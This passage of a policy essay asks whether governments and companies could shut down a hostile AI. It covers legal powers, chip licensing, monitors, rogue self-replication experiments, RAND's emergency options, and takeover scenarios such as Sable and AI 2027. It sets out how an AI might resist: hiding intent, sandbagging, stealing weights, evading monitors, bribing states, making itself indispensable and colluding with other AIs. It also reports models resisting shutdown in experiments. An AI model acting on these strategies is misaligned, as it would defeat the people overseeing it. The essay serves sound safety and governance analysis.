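4. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline everywhere.

The government had not ordered a complete shutdown. But the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company therefore had to disable both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

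The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

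This case gives optimists a good deal of support. One government and one company withdrew a model from customers worldwide within nine hours of the first formal demand and within five hours of a legal order. The company complied even though it disagreed, investors had valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The government also acted on disputed evidence. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. An outside security expert told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and pausing access itself. Still, officials acted before a disaster happened, contrary to what many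 pessimists would expect.

But this was an easy model to withdraw. It had been out for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and they could go back to an older one. The government feared that criminals or foreign states would misuse the model, not that the model was hostile, and nothing suggests that it tried to stay online. Anthropic cut off customers but still had the weights and the machines. Officials also had a poor relationship with the company, which may have made them quicker to act than they would be against a favoured developer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

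### Emergency stops inside companies

A developer that has already decided what to do can act faster than a government. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the activity stops by default, and staff who want to continue have to prove that the alert is false. In Shlegeris's essay, by contrast, sceptics could keep an AI running just by casting doubt on the evidence.

OpenAI's monitoring tools may take up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after detecting a problem, according to Fortune, so an AI could have an hour to act before anyone paused it. Software agents can do a lot in that time. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents gave another a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to happen without human involvement. This would save time but lead to more shutdowns over false alarms, since nobody would check the alerts first.

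The rule is useful only if the monitor detects something. OpenAI's monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, which does not always reflect what the model is doing. The company says it has designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Anthropic has tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that half escaped detection in all ten trials and the monitoring caught only eight every time. Researchers had designed these attacks specially, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch, but a hostile AI would presumably choose the methods that worked best.

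OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Ideally these would be different people. An engineer on night duty should be able to stop a run without fearing for her job, while restarting it should require approval from someone who doesn't lose money from the delay.

### Chips that need a licence

Another approach is to build an off switch into the chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes AI chips that work only with a valid digital licence. A security module on each chip would check for a licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The licence would expire after a set time, and the chip would stop working unless it received a new one.

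To shut down an AI, the regulator would stop renewing the licences for the chips it was using. Nobody would have to reach the building or persuade its owner. How fast this worked would depend on the length of the licences. If they lasted a week and expired on different days, a chip would run for three and a half days on average after the regulator stopped renewing them. If they lasted an hour, every chip would stop within an hour, but a breakdown in the licensing system would stop the chips that hospitals and banks relied on just as quickly. Anyone who stole the regulator's keys could keep a hostile AI running or switch off everyone else's AI.

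CNAS suggested the chips mainly to enforce export controls, and noted that many of the parts already exist. Apple, for example, uses similar security hardware to stop unauthorised apps from running on iPhones. But these parts are not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. Data centres would then need several more years to replace their old chips, so the new ones would not help in a crisis that comes soon.

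Licensed chips could also make joint action easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips with a processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and what it will be able to do. Aarne and Petrie see the main advantage in agreements between states. Such chips could provide the fast verification that makes shutting down first less risky, but a government would still have to believe that its rival had no secret stock of ordinary chips.

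### Legal powers

The US government used export controls to suspend Fable 5. A lawyer who studies AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because the controls were never meant for publicly available software used over the internet. Anthropic complied, but another company might go to court. In a related dispute, a federal judge blocked President Trump's directive that agencies stop using Anthropic's products in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reports.

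The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would give the government a clearer power to have an AI shut down. Large developers would have to maintain the ability to stop their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. Such incidents include an AI sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, obtaining its own weights without permission, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime. According to a statement of support on Lieu's website, no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

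The bill has several gaps:

- It applies to technology that a company makes available to others. A model that the company uses only for its own research, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, might fall outside it.
- It excludes incidents during structured testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped, so lawyers could argue about when the test ended.
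- Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three.
- The fine for disobeying an order is at most $20 million a day, about a ninth of what Anthropic was reportedly earning.

Officials could close some of these gaps, since the bill lets them update its main definitions every year. The bill also requires them to check by audit or inspection that a company has carried out the order. The company must preserve the model's weights. This would help investigators, but the order would then contain the AI without eradicating it.

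Another American proposal goes further. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes wider AI legislation, but would leave existing sites running. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have barred developers from starting to train a very expensive model unless they could shut it down. Supporters of open-weight AI objected that nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, and legislators limited the requirement to copies the developer controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out the largest models even if nobody used them in risky settings. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

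Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. The Act also requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems have a stop button or something similar, though this requirement does not apply yet. The Commission could protect European customers by having a model withdrawn from the European market, but the model could still run in Texas, and the Commission would need American help to shut it down there.

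Britain has no general law on AI, so in an emergency ministers would probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act lets them make temporary regulations, including ones to seize or destroy property, but the regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. These powers would be broad enough to close a data centre in Britain, but few of the largest data centres are there.

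Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service that breaks the rules, and the government can restrict communications across a region in a security emergency. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, it cut most of the region's internet access for about ten months. China could probably order its own data centres to close at least as quickly as any other major power, if its leaders wanted to. Cutting off the internet would contain an AI but leave its computers running.

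### A data centre in an unwilling state

A government might refuse to close a data centre on its territory because it doubts the evidence, profits from the AI or thinks it has the AI under control. The website If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI might seek refuge in such a state. Other countries could offer the state help, threaten sanctions or stop selling it chips and spare parts, but none of these measures would turn off the machines it already had.

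In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that states should agree to shut down all large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and be prepared to use force to uphold the agreement. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. He did not propose that individuals attack data centres.

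Whether this is reasonable depends on how likely a strike is to work and how bad the war would be. Suppose an airstrike has a 70% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. If the two disasters are equally bad, the strike is worthwhile only if the AI has more than about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe without it. If a backup elsewhere lowers the strike's chance of success to 20%, that threshold rises to 50%. Yudkowsky thinks a nuclear war would be far less bad, because some people would survive it and nobody would survive a superintelligence. If the war were a tenth as bad as the AI catastrophe, the 14% threshold would fall to about 1.4%.

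These made-up numbers illustrate why people who agree about the danger can disagree about airstrikes, and how much the decision depends on intelligence about a building in another country. A government that wrongly believed it had found the only copy of the AI could start a war without shutting the AI down.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a less drastic version. They argued that states already have reason to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, and that the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. The paper recommended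 building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere replied that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. A country can see a missile launch within minutes, but it may not know how far a rival's AI has progressed, or agree with the rival about which projects go too far. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to respond to an attack, while this plan requires attacking first. A state that expected sabotage might hide its AI, spread it over more sites or hurry to finish it. Its leaders might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate.

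Earlier attacks on nuclear facilities give some support to both sides. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely believed to have been created by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its weapons programme in secret. Sabotage may therefore delay a programme by months or years but make the next target harder to find. That could be worthwhile against a human government that is still building an AI, but it is less so against an existing AI, which only has to copy a file before the attack to survive it.

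Deterrence also depends on the government controlling the AI. Leaders who feared losing a data centre might pause a project, but if they had already lost control of the AI, threatening them would achieve little. They might want another country's help to destroy it. Then a direct line between the two governments would be more useful than an air strike, because the host government could invite inspectors in, or turn off the power itself and let its rival observe.

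## Whether an AI spread across many networks could be stopped

Cutting the power works best against an AI on machines that officials can identify. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of locating the AI as one of five ways a shutdown order could fail. If an AI has copied itself onto thousands of computers without their owners' knowledge, nobody has a list of which ones to switch off.

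In a scenario researchers call rogue replication, an AI uses the internet to copy itself onto computers around the world, and the copies then coordinate. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR published in November 2024, is an early description of this threat.

The idea has since moved closer to the mainstream. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, described how an AI might escape its developer without hacking anything, by renting computing power from a cloud company that might not know who its customer was.

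Two sceptics in the same article, Vishal Misra of Columbia University and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, blamed the Hugging Face attack on lax security and negligence. They may be right, but an AI that escaped because people were careless could be just as hard to find as one that planned its escape.

### A race between copying and removal

Suppose the number of copies doubles every seven days if nobody interferes. That is growth of about 10.4% a day, since 2^(1/7) ≈ 1.104. To keep the number steady, defenders have to remove about 9.4% of the copies every day (1 − 2^(−1/7)). If they start 28 days late, the copies will have doubled four times, so there will be 16 times as many.

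Delay does even more damage if defenders can clean only a fixed number of machines a day. If they can clean 500 a day and start when there are 1,000 copies, they finish on the third day. But once there are more than about 4,800 copies, over 500 new ones appear every day and the defenders never catch up. The AI would grow from 1,000 copies to 4,800 in only 16 days.

The same arithmetic shows why eradication is much harder than containment. If defenders removed all but one copy and then stopped looking, there would be more than 1,000 again ten weeks later.

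Real growth would be less regular than this. It would slow as the AI ran out of poorly defended machines, and defenders would probably improve with practice. The doubling time could also be much shorter than a week. If copies doubled every day, defenders would have to remove half of them daily to keep the number from growing.

### How well AIs can copy themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for the skills they would need to copy themselves. *RepliBench* (2025), which introduced the tests, divides the process into obtaining resources, acquiring the model weights, starting a copy on new machines and keeping it running there. Five leading models attempted 86 tasks. They did not yet pose a credible threat, but they succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving fast.

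The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that on 11 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. It also reports that they were better at obtaining money and computing power than at starting copies of themselves and keeping them running.

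A model can do well at the separate steps and still fail to complete them all, and the institute thought the models it tested were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. It also warned that even a perfect score would not show that a model could do this, or would try to without being told.

More recently, Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested the whole process by asking AI agents to break into another computer, install the necessary software and start a working copy there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* (2026) reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In one run, an agent built on Qwen 3.6, whose weights are public, left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Agents built on closed models such as Claude could not access their own weights, so they installed a copy of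 Qwen instead.

Palisade then estimated what would happen if agents could spread this easily everywhere. Its simulator produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours, doubling the number about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. The computers in the experiment had weak defences, the researchers told the agents which ones to attack, and the simulator assumes that targets never run out. The experiment shows that an AI can now carry out every step when conditions are easy, but an AI outside the experiment would have to find its own suitable machines.

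### Scarce chips

Few machines can run a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training, takes up about 500 gigabytes even if each parameter needs only half a byte. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model would need at least seven of them. Companies that own such chips usually guard them well and are likely to notice if someone else is using them.

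An AI could rent chips instead, but at $2 an hour for each chip, a copy running on eight would cost about $140,000 a year, and 10,000 copies would cost $1.4 billion. A few copies might support themselves by working or stealing. A very large number would need an income that investigators could trace, or would have to take over other people's machines.

A smaller model could spread much further than a large one. If there were 20 million data-centre chips in the world and an AI could break into 1% of them, it could run at most 25,000 copies of a model that needs eight chips. If the model needed only an ordinary computer and the AI could break into 1% of a billion of those, it could run ten million copies.

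This is why recent research on small models is worrying. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AIs could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They found that a model with nine billion parameters could get an AI running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps, but they made mistakes when combining them.

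GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman calculate that small models, if they keep improving at their historical rate, will match them by the end of 2026. They expect that an AI of this kind might take days to double its number of copies and would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

A small model that can copy itself is still a much weaker opponent than a frontier model. It might disrupt many services, but it would not match the hundreds of millions of skilled workers in Karnofsky's calculation. Chip scarcity is therefore a better argument against a capable AI spreading everywhere than against a small model doing so.

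The argument also weakens over time. The AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing an AI with a given level of ability has fallen quickly. If this continues, a future television box might run a model as capable as one that needs a data centre today. Defenders would also have better AI by then, but far more machines to search.

### The Conficker worm

Nobody has had to remove a rogue AI from millions of computers, but security experts have fought simpler programs that copy themselves. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help. In late 2008, it began infecting Windows computers through a flaw for which many owners had not installed Microsoft's fix. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers that someone can control remotely. Each day, they checked a different set of web addresses for instructions.

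In early 2009 more than 30 companies, internet registries, universities and government agencies formed the Conficker Working Group, according to Route Fifty (2011). Its members included the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The group blocked the worm's web addresses before its author could use them. Many of the addresses were in other countries' domains, so the group needed help from abroad. The *Conficker Summary and Review* by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, describes trust between the participants as critical.

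By the end of March, Conficker's author had adapted with a new version that used many more web addresses and let infected machines communicate directly with each other. In April, another version became active on already infected computers, so the blockade had not fully worked. Containing the worm took nearly a year of work, according to ICANN (2010).

The Conficker Working Group thought its biggest success was keeping Conficker's author from taking control of the botnet. Its biggest failure was that it could not clean the infected computers, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. The group also regretted that nobody had identified the author, despite Microsoft's offer of a $250,000 reward.

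The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, reviewed the group's effort against Conficker. Millions of machines were still infected in January 2011, two years after the group had formed, according to Dark Reading's article on the study, *Combating Conficker* (2011). Route Fifty reports that the study described the effort as a good model for future cyber defence but found that the federal government had contributed little.

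Optimists can point to Conficker, which competitors and officials in many countries contained together with no treaty and little help from Washington. The working group could persuade a few dozen organisations to block web addresses, but this did not clean the infected computers. That depended on millions of owners, many of whom did not know anything was wrong.

Owners act much faster when they can see a problem. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, but six days after the update CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online.

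A rogue AI would be harder to contain than Conficker because each copy could decide for itself what to do, even if defenders blocked instructions from its author. But a large model uses far more memory and electricity than Conficker did, so the owner of an infected machine would be more likely to notice it.

### Nuclear explosions in space

If ordinary methods failed, a government might consider desperate ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper by Vermeer (2025), examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with effects around the world. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread globally or soon will, and that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to both people and the US government.

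The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which causes a sudden high voltage in wires and circuits on the ground. This can damage electronics or force them to restart. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable.

Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than 75% of the maximum field strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Larger bombs would not help much, because above a certain size they hardly increase the strength of the pulse. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and nobody knows how long that would take.

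Vermeer thinks this could work only if four assumptions hold:

1. The pulses damage enough of the machines that the AI needs. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may have good shielding too. Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage there would be without setting off a real pulse.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them to the right places.
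3. The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers do not retaliate. Without convincing explanations beforehand, the launches would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

The United States has several thousand warheads, so the number of weapons may be the least of these problems. The third assumption is much harder to satisfy. The electromagnetic pulses could destroy power grids and telephone networks that people would need to survive and coordinate a response, while the AI might keep running on shielded robots or restore itself from backups. A copy of the AI's weights on an unplugged hard drive might well also survive.

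Vermeer concludes that the assumptions are extremely unlikely to all hold at once, especially if the effect has to be global. He adds that if officials knew where the AI was, they would do better to cut power to the data centres running it or to the surrounding region.

### Shutting down the internet

The second measure is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, which a government might combine.

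| What defenders would disrupt | What it would take | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell each other how to reach addresses | Control of nearly all the largest network companies at once, most of them probably outside the United States | It might set up new routes through smaller or private networks |
| Domain names, which computers translate into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run the system's 13 root servers | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
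| Physical connections between networks | Thousands of people disconnecting cables at hundreds of sites | It could use private cables, satellites and connections within countries |

Attacking domain names might be the easiest of these to arrange, because nine of the 12 organisations are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But it might do the least harm to the AI, because domain names exist to save people from remembering numbers, and a capable AI could remember the numbers. Many computers also keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day.

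Physically shutting down the whole internet is not realistic because there are more than 1,000 exchange points (buildings where networks connect) and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. But traffic is concentrated in a few places, and Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most of it.

Even a partial shutdown could make it easier to remove copies of an AI faster than it makes new ones. Sending the 500-gigabyte weights of a large model takes about 67 minutes at a gigabit per second, but more than four and a half days at ten megabits per second. If the shutdown lengthened the copies' doubling time from seven days to 28, defenders would have to remove only 2.4% of them each day to stop their number from growing, down from 9.4%. A shutdown would help much less against a small model, because the weights of one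 with nine billion parameters could fit into 4.5 gigabytes, which takes an hour to send even at the slower speed.

Shutting down the internet would help only if it slowed the AI more than it slowed the people hunting it, who depend on the internet too. If they could remove only 2% of the copies a day without it, instead of 10%, the number of copies would go from falling to rising, and they would have done better to leave the internet on. During a shutdown, they would need radios or separate networks, and instructions agreed on beforehand.

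Disconnecting networks would seriously harm the public, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the industrial systems that run power and water supplies all use the internet. Vermeer describes these methods as containment at best. They don't remove any copies of the AI, so someone would still have to find and delete it before it was safe to reconnect everything.

### Software that hunts the AI

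The third measure is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes two types. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Either tool would have to break into computers and operate there without their owners' help, which is what makes the rogue AI dangerous. The vermin would also have to modify themselves to keep up with the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Designers could include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

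Hunter/killer AI has a similar problem, because it may need a lot of freedom to defeat an adaptable opponent, and the more freedom it has, the harder it is to control. Vermeer suspects it might not be possible to make a tool that is both effective enough and safe enough. Its main advantage would be legal access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal. It would lose that advantage if governments had switched off the data centres to stop the rogue AI.

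Even simple software released with good intentions can cause trouble. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that removed the Blaster worm and tried to install the update that would keep Blaster out. Welchia created so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to protect, including the US Navy's. A program that was sent to remove a hostile AI and could change its own code might do more serious damage and would be harder to recall.

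Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative but still thinks they are more likely to work than nuclear explosions or an internet shutdown. He suggests combining the measures. Governments might release the hunters first, then restrict the internet to stop the AI from spreading again, and use nuclear explosions only if everything else failed. The order matters because the hunters could not easily reach infected machines after a shutdown.

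### What Vermeer leaves out

Vermeer's paper is pessimistic partly because of what he left out. He excluded local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He also excluded air strikes and high-powered microwave weapons, because they seemed hard to use on a global scale. He says the local measures and negotiation would still probably be critical parts of an overall strategy.

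So his paper is strong evidence that the United States could not rely on a single dramatic act, carried out alone after the AI had spread, but much weaker evidence that many governments and companies acting together would fail. Local measures might cover the whole world if many were taken at once. Countries have also shown that they can isolate themselves. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for about five days.

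Conficker's history suggests that copies surviving in one country could undo local measures elsewhere. Suppose 20 countries had equal numbers of copies, and 19 of them removed every copy on the first day. If the copies in the last country kept doubling every seven days, they would reach the original worldwide total in about a month. The other 19 would have to keep that country's networks cut off from their own, persuade it to join them, or clean up repeatedly.

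Governments might end up tolerating some copies. *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes so many rogue AIs that nobody could eliminate them without closing most data centres. Governments decide that this would cost too much, so they go after the most harmful AIs first and build systems to monitor how people use computing power. This would be reasonable if the AIs mostly committed crimes or caused a nuisance, but reckless if even one of them could become much more capable while the authorities were busy with the others.

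Local measures are not ready to use either. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's power quickly. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which Smith and colleagues describe, wanted these measures prepared before a crisis. Vermeer agrees, arguing that planning ahead would allow local, national and regional responses that there would be no time to negotiate from scratch. He also thinks the lack of reliable tools makes it more important to prevent an AI from spreading at all.

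Ordinary computer security would be some of the most useful preparation. Every flaw that owners fix in advance leaves an AI one fewer way to spread, which lengthens its doubling time and leaves defenders with fewer copies to remove. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work if a criminal or a hostile state were directing it.

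## How the AI could anticipate and counter the response

A plan for stopping a hostile AI has to work even if the AI knows about it. Governments pass laws, hold exercises and negotiate with each other, and much of this is documented online. A capable AI could use that information to predict people's response and act first, though people could then adapt.

### Five countermeasures

A hostile AI could try to defeat a shutdown in at least five ways.

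| Countermeasure | What the AI does | Step it mainly attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Casting doubt | Offers innocent explanations for the evidence, or points to another culprit | Recognising the danger in time |
| Separate offers | Promises one state, company or faction something valuable for staying out | Taking the same side |
| Indispensability | Takes over work that people can't easily do without it | Acting together, because a shutdown costs everyone more |
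| Threats | Warns that it will cause harm if anyone tries to shut it down | Acting together, because whoever moves first may suffer most |
| Early action | Spreads, or disables what people need for a shutdown, before they are ready | The means of shutdown |

Threats and offers reveal the AI's intentions, so an AI that is still pretending to be friendly, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, can't use them openly. But it can cast doubt on evidence, prepare in secret and make itself useful.

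The AI's best option may be to make itself useful, because this doesn't look like an attack and the developer will gladly help. In the two-state shutdown game, where each state lost 10 by shutting the AI down and the chance of catastrophe was 30%, a state had to be 33% confident that the other would join in. If both states rely on the AI so heavily that they would each lose 25, they need to be 83% confident. If they would each lose more than 30, neither should shut the AI down even if the other certainly would.

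Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, though mostly in contrived settings.

### A secret offer to one of two states

Suppose that rival states A and B are deciding whether to shut down an AI that runs in both of them. The costs are the same as before, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 100 unless both shut down. The AI secretly offers B something worth 25 if it keeps its machines running, such as a military advantage over A. B can now expect to lose these amounts:

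| | Without the offer | With the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Both states shut down | 10 | 10 |
| Only B shuts down | 40 | 40 |
| Only A shuts down | 30 | 5 |
| Neither shuts down | 30 | 5 |

Without the offer, B would shut down its machines if it was confident enough that A would too. With the offer, B does better by keeping them running whatever A does. It might still promise to shut them down, because that could persuade A to weaken itself. If A believes the promise and shuts down alone, it can expect to lose 40. If A finds out about the offer, it should keep its own machines running and accept a loss of 30, in which case the AI has stopped both states from shutting down by bribing only B.

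A may change its mind even if it only suspects that the AI has offered B a bribe. Suppose A thinks that B would shut down 90% of the time if the AI had not bribed it. When the chance of catastrophe is 30%, A should still shut down unless it thinks there is at least a 63% chance that B has accepted a bribe. When the chance of catastrophe is 12%, A needs to be much more confident in B, and an 8% chance that B has accepted is enough to stop it. The AI might create that much suspicion with one forged document, without offering B anything.

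An AI with nothing to give yet could promise to spare B after a takeover. By accepting, B would take a risk similar to the one Cortés's native allies took. If A is certain to shut down and the chance of catastrophe is 30%, B should accept only if it is more than 67% confident that the AI will keep its word. If the chance of catastrophe is 12%, B needs to be only 17% confident, so the promise is most tempting when the danger seems small.

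B could instead show the offer to A. An AI that tries to buy protection from a shutdown has given both states good evidence that it is hostile. If the offer convinced them that the chance of catastrophe was 50% rather than 12%, each would need only 20% confidence in the other. States could encourage disclosure by agreeing in advance to reward any government that reports an offer. But A might still wonder whether B had hidden a second offer.

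### The Sable story

Two detailed takeover scenarios describe how an AI might overcome human resistance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. While working overnight on maths problems using 200,000 chips, Sable realises that its goals conflict with the company's. It could solve the most famous of the problems but holds back to avoid attention. After Galvanic releases it to customers, Sable steals its own weights and runs a hidden copy on 2,000 chips. Intelligence agencies notice its break-ins but blame foreign hackers.

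Sable worries most about other AIs. It sabotages competing developers, but it can't reach some military laboratories because their computers are not connected to the internet. It acts before it is certain it is in danger, causing a pandemic that gives most people cancer. The evidence points to a reckless researcher and a laboratory accident.

Humanity then unites. Every country contributes its AI chips to run a smaller version of Sable, which designs a cure for each patient, and engineers double its speed within a week. A tenth of the world's people still die within six months. Robots controlled by Sable take over the jobs of the dead, and the survivors work hard to keep Sable's data centres and factories running.

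The story depends on people blaming other people for the disease. They cooperate to fight it about as well as any optimist could hope, but they put Sable, the AI that caused it, in charge of the cure. By the time anyone could learn that Sable was responsible, they need it to survive.

This assumption looks weaker after 2026. Investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to AI agents within days, and they would probably consider an AI a suspect in any later disaster. But unlike OpenAI's agents, Sable leaves a human culprit for them to find.

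The blogger Scott Alexander objected in a 2025 review that Yudkowsky and Soares's story relies on a new technique that suddenly makes one AI far more capable. If progress were more gradual, people would have more experience with slightly weaker AIs and might be less trusting. Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending is a prediction, and that they could have written about thousands of AIs waiting for the right day to act together.

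Sable is also lucky. At several points it tries many plans at once, and one unspecified plan works. If each of a dozen plans has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 93% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of exposing the AI, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will, and a real AI would have to take this risk repeatedly.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

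In the second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), people do suspect the AI. The leading American developer has a model called Agent-4, which is secretly working against it. Weaker AIs that monitor Agent-4 help uncover signs of sabotage, and someone leaks the findings. A fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

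A committee of company and government officials nevertheless votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial, and China's leading developer is only two months behind. The scenario's "race" ending begins here.

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. Agent-5 gives such good advice that almost everyone with access talks to it for hours each day. It makes sure the committee never sees evidence alarming enough to make it stop. China's leader offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the company asks the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Agent-5 considers an open coup too risky because people could probably still shut it down.

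Most critics lose credibility as the disasters they predicted don't happen. The leading American and Chinese AIs then secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. After a costly arms race, the AIs propose a peace treaty that would replace them both with a jointly designed AI. People on both sides celebrate, but the new AI serves the old AIs' goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030.

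This ending assumes that leaders will trust their own AI for as long as they fear a foreign rival more than they fear the AI. *AI 2027* argues that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes the scenario easier to believe than one in which an AI has to fool investigators all over the world.

But a vote of 6–4 could easily go the other way. The scenario does not treat the leaders' mistake as inevitable, since it has a second ending in which the United States slows down and humans stay in control. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also show that a leading developer will sometimes stop work on its best models, at least for a few weeks.

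Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives AI superpowers to only one side, when defenders would have powerful AI too. He also thought the final biological attack was far less certain to succeed than the scenario suggests. The second objection matters less here, because by 2030 the AI in the scenario already controls the armies and much of the economy, so people would need to stop it long before then.

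### How persuasive AIs are

Both scenarios need an AI that can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models with skilled humans in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities.

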